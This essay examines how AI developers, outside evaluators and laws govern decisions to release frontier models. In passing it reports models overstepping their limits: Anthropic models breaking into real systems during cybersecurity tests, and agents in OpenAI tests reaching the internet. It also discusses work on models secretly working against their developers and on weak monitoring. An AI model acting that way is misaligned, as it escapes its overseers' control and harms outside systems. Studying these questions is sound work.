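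The research stage has a separate control. OpenAI wrote in September that it believed developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that, by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. A researcher starting a job gets an identification number from a system called Control Room. Before producing output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If Control Room stops working, all requests are refused.

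This makes refusal the default, so a researcher who forgets to ask for approval cannot go ahead. But Control Room can only check that somebody approved the safety case. If the research team's own manager can approve it after a quick look, the system will enforce that decision even though the review was weak.

The board committee also has less control over the rules than over releases. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions, and the committee receives important ones "for oversight", but the framework does not require the committee's approval. After the committee refuses a release, the criteria could be loosened and the next model could pass without the committee having approved the change.

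### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic scored well for its risk officer because its policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer and describes the job in detail. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive decided whether a model could be released. They had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The policy also let employees report possible breaches anonymously, with a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer.

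That month, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief scientist. Kaplan has the knowledge to judge the evidence and enough standing to be heard, which the junior official in charge of the Nimrod safety case lacked. But a chief scientist helps build the models and has a large stake in their success. NASA's investigators wanted the technical authority to have no such connection to the project. Anthropic could keep Kaplan's expertise and add independence by requiring a second approval from someone who does not help develop models.

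The trust is more independent because its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to choose a majority of the board, which could change the company's direction over time, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent release. The trust can also now request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which could give it evidence that the executives have not selected. Neither power gives it the right to approve each release.

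A sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is understandable for an untested structure. But the trustees may hesitate to make a very costly decision if shareholders could respond by weakening the trust.

### Going around the reviewers

All these designs depend on people asking the body before they release something. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, and Microsoft later said that models reaching certain capability thresholds went to the board for review before their first release or their use in other products.

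Before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023, however, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that the test bypassed the joint board and that OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but confirmed that it had after the investigation appeared.

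Microsoft has also written that the joint board reviewed GPT-4. Both accounts can be true, because a board can review a model and still have no say in one of its early uses. Anyone checking such a board's record should therefore start from a list of everything the company released or tested on the public, not the list of reviews.

The board could do little in practice to stop the test, because Microsoft already had the model. A stronger arrangement would deny the product team access to a new model until the reviewers approve, much as Control Room does for research jobs.

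People can also claim an exemption that the reviewers never gave. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said this was incorrect and that she did not believe Altman was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This is one person's account of a private conversation, and Murati now runs a competing company. A rule that only the safety board can exempt a model from its review, and must do so in writing, would have made the dispute unnecessary.

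Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that OpenAI's board had "voiced extreme concern" because the company released ChatGPT without telling it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI. These ties are a reason for caution about her testimony, although it fits with McCauley's experience with the test in India.

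### Whether an internal veto holds

Critics of internal oversight can argue that people appointed by the company will give way when refusing has serious consequences, as Thiokol's managers did the night before Challenger's launch. In a more recent example, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

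That dispute shows that a board with full legal authority can still be unable to use it if employees and investors refuse to accept its decision, although the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model. Murati told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves better. A committee that refuses a release because the model failed a criterion everyone agreed on months earlier can defend its decision much more easily than one that says it has lost confidence in someone.

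Defenders of internal oversight reply that outsiders know too little and act too slowly. The argument is strong when something goes wrong during a test. When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, an outside regulator could not have read the logs, understood the problem and ordered a stop in the day or so before the agents got back onto the internet. Someone inside the company has to be able to stop a test, preferably without needing permission from anyone who wants it to continue.

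The need for speed is a weaker argument for relying on employees when the decision is whether to release a model. A company usually knows weeks ahead that it wants to release one, so outsiders have time to look at the evidence if the company shares it. They may still miss details that employees would notice, but the company can reduce this problem by letting evaluators work inside it. The need for speed justifies giving employees the power to stop work, but not leaving the company as the only judge of whether it may resume that work or release the result.

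Internal refusals would also be more likely to stand if they were harder to overrule. The hospital could require the patient safety committee's approval before the system goes live, and any member could postpone the decision for a week by objecting. The committee would have an analyst who was not paid from the project's budget. To overrule a refusal, the chief executive would have to send the hospital's board a signed explanation along with the committee's reasons, and wait for the board to vote before launching.

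The chief executive could still win that vote. But the board would know what the committee had found, and the director of nursing's refusal could no longer go unnoticed because someone else was willing to sign.

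## Checks from outside the organisation

If the hospital's board sided with the chief executive, patients might never learn that the committee had refused. An outside inspector with access to the records could discover the refusal and ask whether the committee had been right.

The inspector could start with compliance, meaning whether the hospital followed its own rule. The minutes would show whether the committee voted before the launch. Checking the evidence would take longer, because new nurses would have to relabel a sample of messages to see whether the system missed only 6. The inspector could also ask whether the rule was adequate. A hospital that allowed 50 missed messages per 1,000 could prove with excellent data that it followed its rule and still endanger patients.

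AI safety laws mostly deal with compliance. Evaluators who work inside AI companies can examine some of the evidence, but only on terms the companies accept. Hardly anyone outside a company can reject its release rule as too weak.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would verify that Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models (pledge quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

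Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

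METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

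Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal problems before the reviewer reads it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

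Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One co-author of a METR report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR's updated policy would require that person to withdraw from the work.

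METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety arguments several times, so Gyges goes too far in arguing that it is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its goodwill to be a meaningful check. But an evaluator that could lose access at short notice still has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, such as two years, and promising to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

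### When the evidence stays private

In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment, under a separate agreement from the one for the embedded team. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

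Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable concern when the danger under study is rapid AI progress. But the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusion, so they have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

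METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra argues that outside scientists could then form their own views, and everyone could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. If a company has a good reason for secrecy, a second evaluator could read the redacted material and state whether it supports the first one's conclusion.

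### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms in a critical account of the announcement:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
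| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives each group some of the resources its own researchers use, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

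Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it gives OpenAI some control over undocumented evidence. Sometimes only an employee can tell an outsider that a team skipped a check or that a manager discouraged an objection.

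Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Most importantly for release decisions, none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Readers of their reports could learn a lot about OpenAI's models and still not know whether an approver had ignored a failed criterion.

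Transluce may get closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to run a follow-up of about eight weeks. OpenAI plans to include information on how test results affect its release decisions. Goodfire's work, however, looks to Mowshowitz like a contract to help OpenAI's researchers. It could make the models safer, but the public should not count it as independent oversight.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

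An outside reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still find its argument poor. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It claimed that the models probably could not do much harm undetected, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit most of the harm if Anthropic was wrong.

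Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

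The reason for the low risk matters to whoever approves the next model. Good safeguards may also work on a model's successor, but if the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, that protection shrinks with every improvement. An approver who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic wouldn't know why the risk was low.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Suppose that such methods produce a reassuring report 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. If an approver starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, a reassuring report should lower that only to

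(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16

or 16%. The real figures are unknown, but a company should estimate how often its methods would miss a problem before it relies on them.

The review was fairly light because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. That is to its credit, although outsiders can't easily judge how a company uses a veto because they may never hear about a review it blocks. Anthropic gave up its veto when it embedded the METR team.

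METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR could publish that disagreement but could not settle it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so anyone comparing the two reports has to check which definition each used.

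These reviews can improve a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. But the review came too late to inform the release of the report's main model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on sale since February.

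### Organisational gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can also learn from trying to argue against a published safety case. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three counter-arguments, one of them about the organisation rather than the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that aviation, nuclear power and medical device companies never treat product tests as sufficient, and must also show that they have sound procedures for building and managing the product. The reviewers found no such evidence in the safety case.

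Google DeepMind's safety case did not make clear who would use the model. The company wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search and Android. A mistake by a model with access to Search or Android could affect far more people than a mistake in a research project. The safety case also did not explain in practical terms how people would supervise the model, or whether they could keep up with its output.

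Google DeepMind had not defined the "severe harm" it wanted to rule out, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They also asked how long the safety case would remain valid. The question mattered because the argument depended on Gemini lacking certain abilities, some of which are useful in products and which developers are trying to improve. A safety case should state which result would make it invalid, or people may keep citing it after it has stopped being true.

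The review identifies what outsiders could not verify, but Google DeepMind may have had hazard assessments and supervision plans that it did not publish. The reviewers stressed that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They recommended that a developer with confidential evidence should at least say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. An approver can use the review's list of missing items to question a safety case before signing it.

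### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer can still weaken its criteria without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could apparently loosen a limit, release a model the next day, and publish its reasons weeks later.

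Only California's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher contrasts this with Anthropic's annual revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If delaying a model by a week reduced that week's revenue by 1%, the delay would cost about $3.8 million. The fine alone therefore gives a company little reason to wait, though a public finding that it had broken the law might hurt it more.

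New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish their own frameworks but does not stop them from lowering their criteria. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

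Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits, which start in 2028, should make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules. But an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework cannot object if the company loosened the framework beforehand. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

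Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised the same document for containing no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to regulating the release decision. Developers who sign it promise to define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, they have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Developers choose the limits and can change them, but they must record what they changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the new framework within five business days.

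The code is voluntary, but developers use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Developers that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. European regulators can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 does not create. Regulators therefore have some means of challenging a weak criterion, if they are willing to dispute a company's own risk assessment.

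### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards was an early test of SB 53. California does not appear to have announced a finding by early December.

SB 53 changed the dispute because breaking a published framework can now be illegal as well as embarrassing. But as Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model is released. If a company can defend itself by showing that its rule was ambiguous, the law also gives it a reason to write ambiguous rules.

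Tax authorities deal with a similar problem by letting taxpayers ask in advance how a rule applies to them. A regulator could do the same for safety frameworks and publish its answers. Under such a system, OpenAI and its critics would have known the answer before the launch.

### Who should write the standards

Gallagher argues that better audits will not help much while companies write the standards they are audited against. In the United States, an independent nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for public companies under the supervision of a federal regulator, so a company cannot redefine profit after a bad year. An equivalent body for AI could set minimum safety criteria and decide when they should change.

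Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a variation in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve them. These bodies would compete, which might produce better methods than a single regulator could. They might also compete by being lenient with the companies that choose them, so the government would have to be ready to revoke their licences.

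Critics object that the science is moving too fast for such standards. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, has argued that policymakers cannot yet define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. Cotra similarly says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks the most urgent need is much more public evidence, with outside investigators working more like scientists than auditors. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a lack of stable scientific consensus.

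This objection is strong against fixed numerical limits on poorly understood risks. A standard-setter that picked a number today could easily pick the wrong one, and companies might then train their models to pass the test. Cotra still expects the industry to need shared, uniformly enforced standards, so the objection is partly about when to set them.

An independent body could set rules for how a company makes release decisions without knowing how to measure deception. It could require the company to set its criteria before testing, announce changes to them in advance, and apply the old criteria to models already in testing. Such rules would work whichever tests the company used, and an auditor could check compliance from dated documents. They would not guarantee good criteria, but they would make it much harder to replace a criterion just because a model had failed to meet it.

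OpenAI now supports more outside oversight. Its head of global affairs acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI companies largely set their own rules, and he endorsed two Californian bills on independent assessment. SB 813 would create a process for approving organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards of independence and transparency for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by September and were on their way to the governor. The bills could produce better auditors, but those auditors would still need a good standard to apply.

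### Protecting staff who speak up

Outsiders often depend on employees to tell them where to look. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and keep them updated on what happens to their reports.

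The protection has gaps. An engineer whose job does not involve safety may notice that a team has skipped a test, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer that breaks its framework has probably broken SB 53, but it may avoid a violation by loosening the framework first. An employee who objects to the change would then have no breach to report, and would need to show that the decision posed a specific and substantial danger.

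OpenAI's recent firing of three safety researchers may also discourage people from talking to evaluators. The three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since companies have secrets to protect and the public does not know exactly what the researchers shared. But other employees now have to guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator.

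One of the three, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. Another researcher, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the time of the firings. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's view that the industry needs to change its culture as well as its rules. These accounts come from people who left on bad terms or in protest, but who had direct knowledge of how the company prepared its safety evidence.

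A company can reduce the uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and promising not to punish them for sharing it. Anthropic has partly done this by encouraging employees to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risk. The hospital could give the nurses in its pilot clinics the inspector's phone number and written permission to discuss any message they think the system got wrong.
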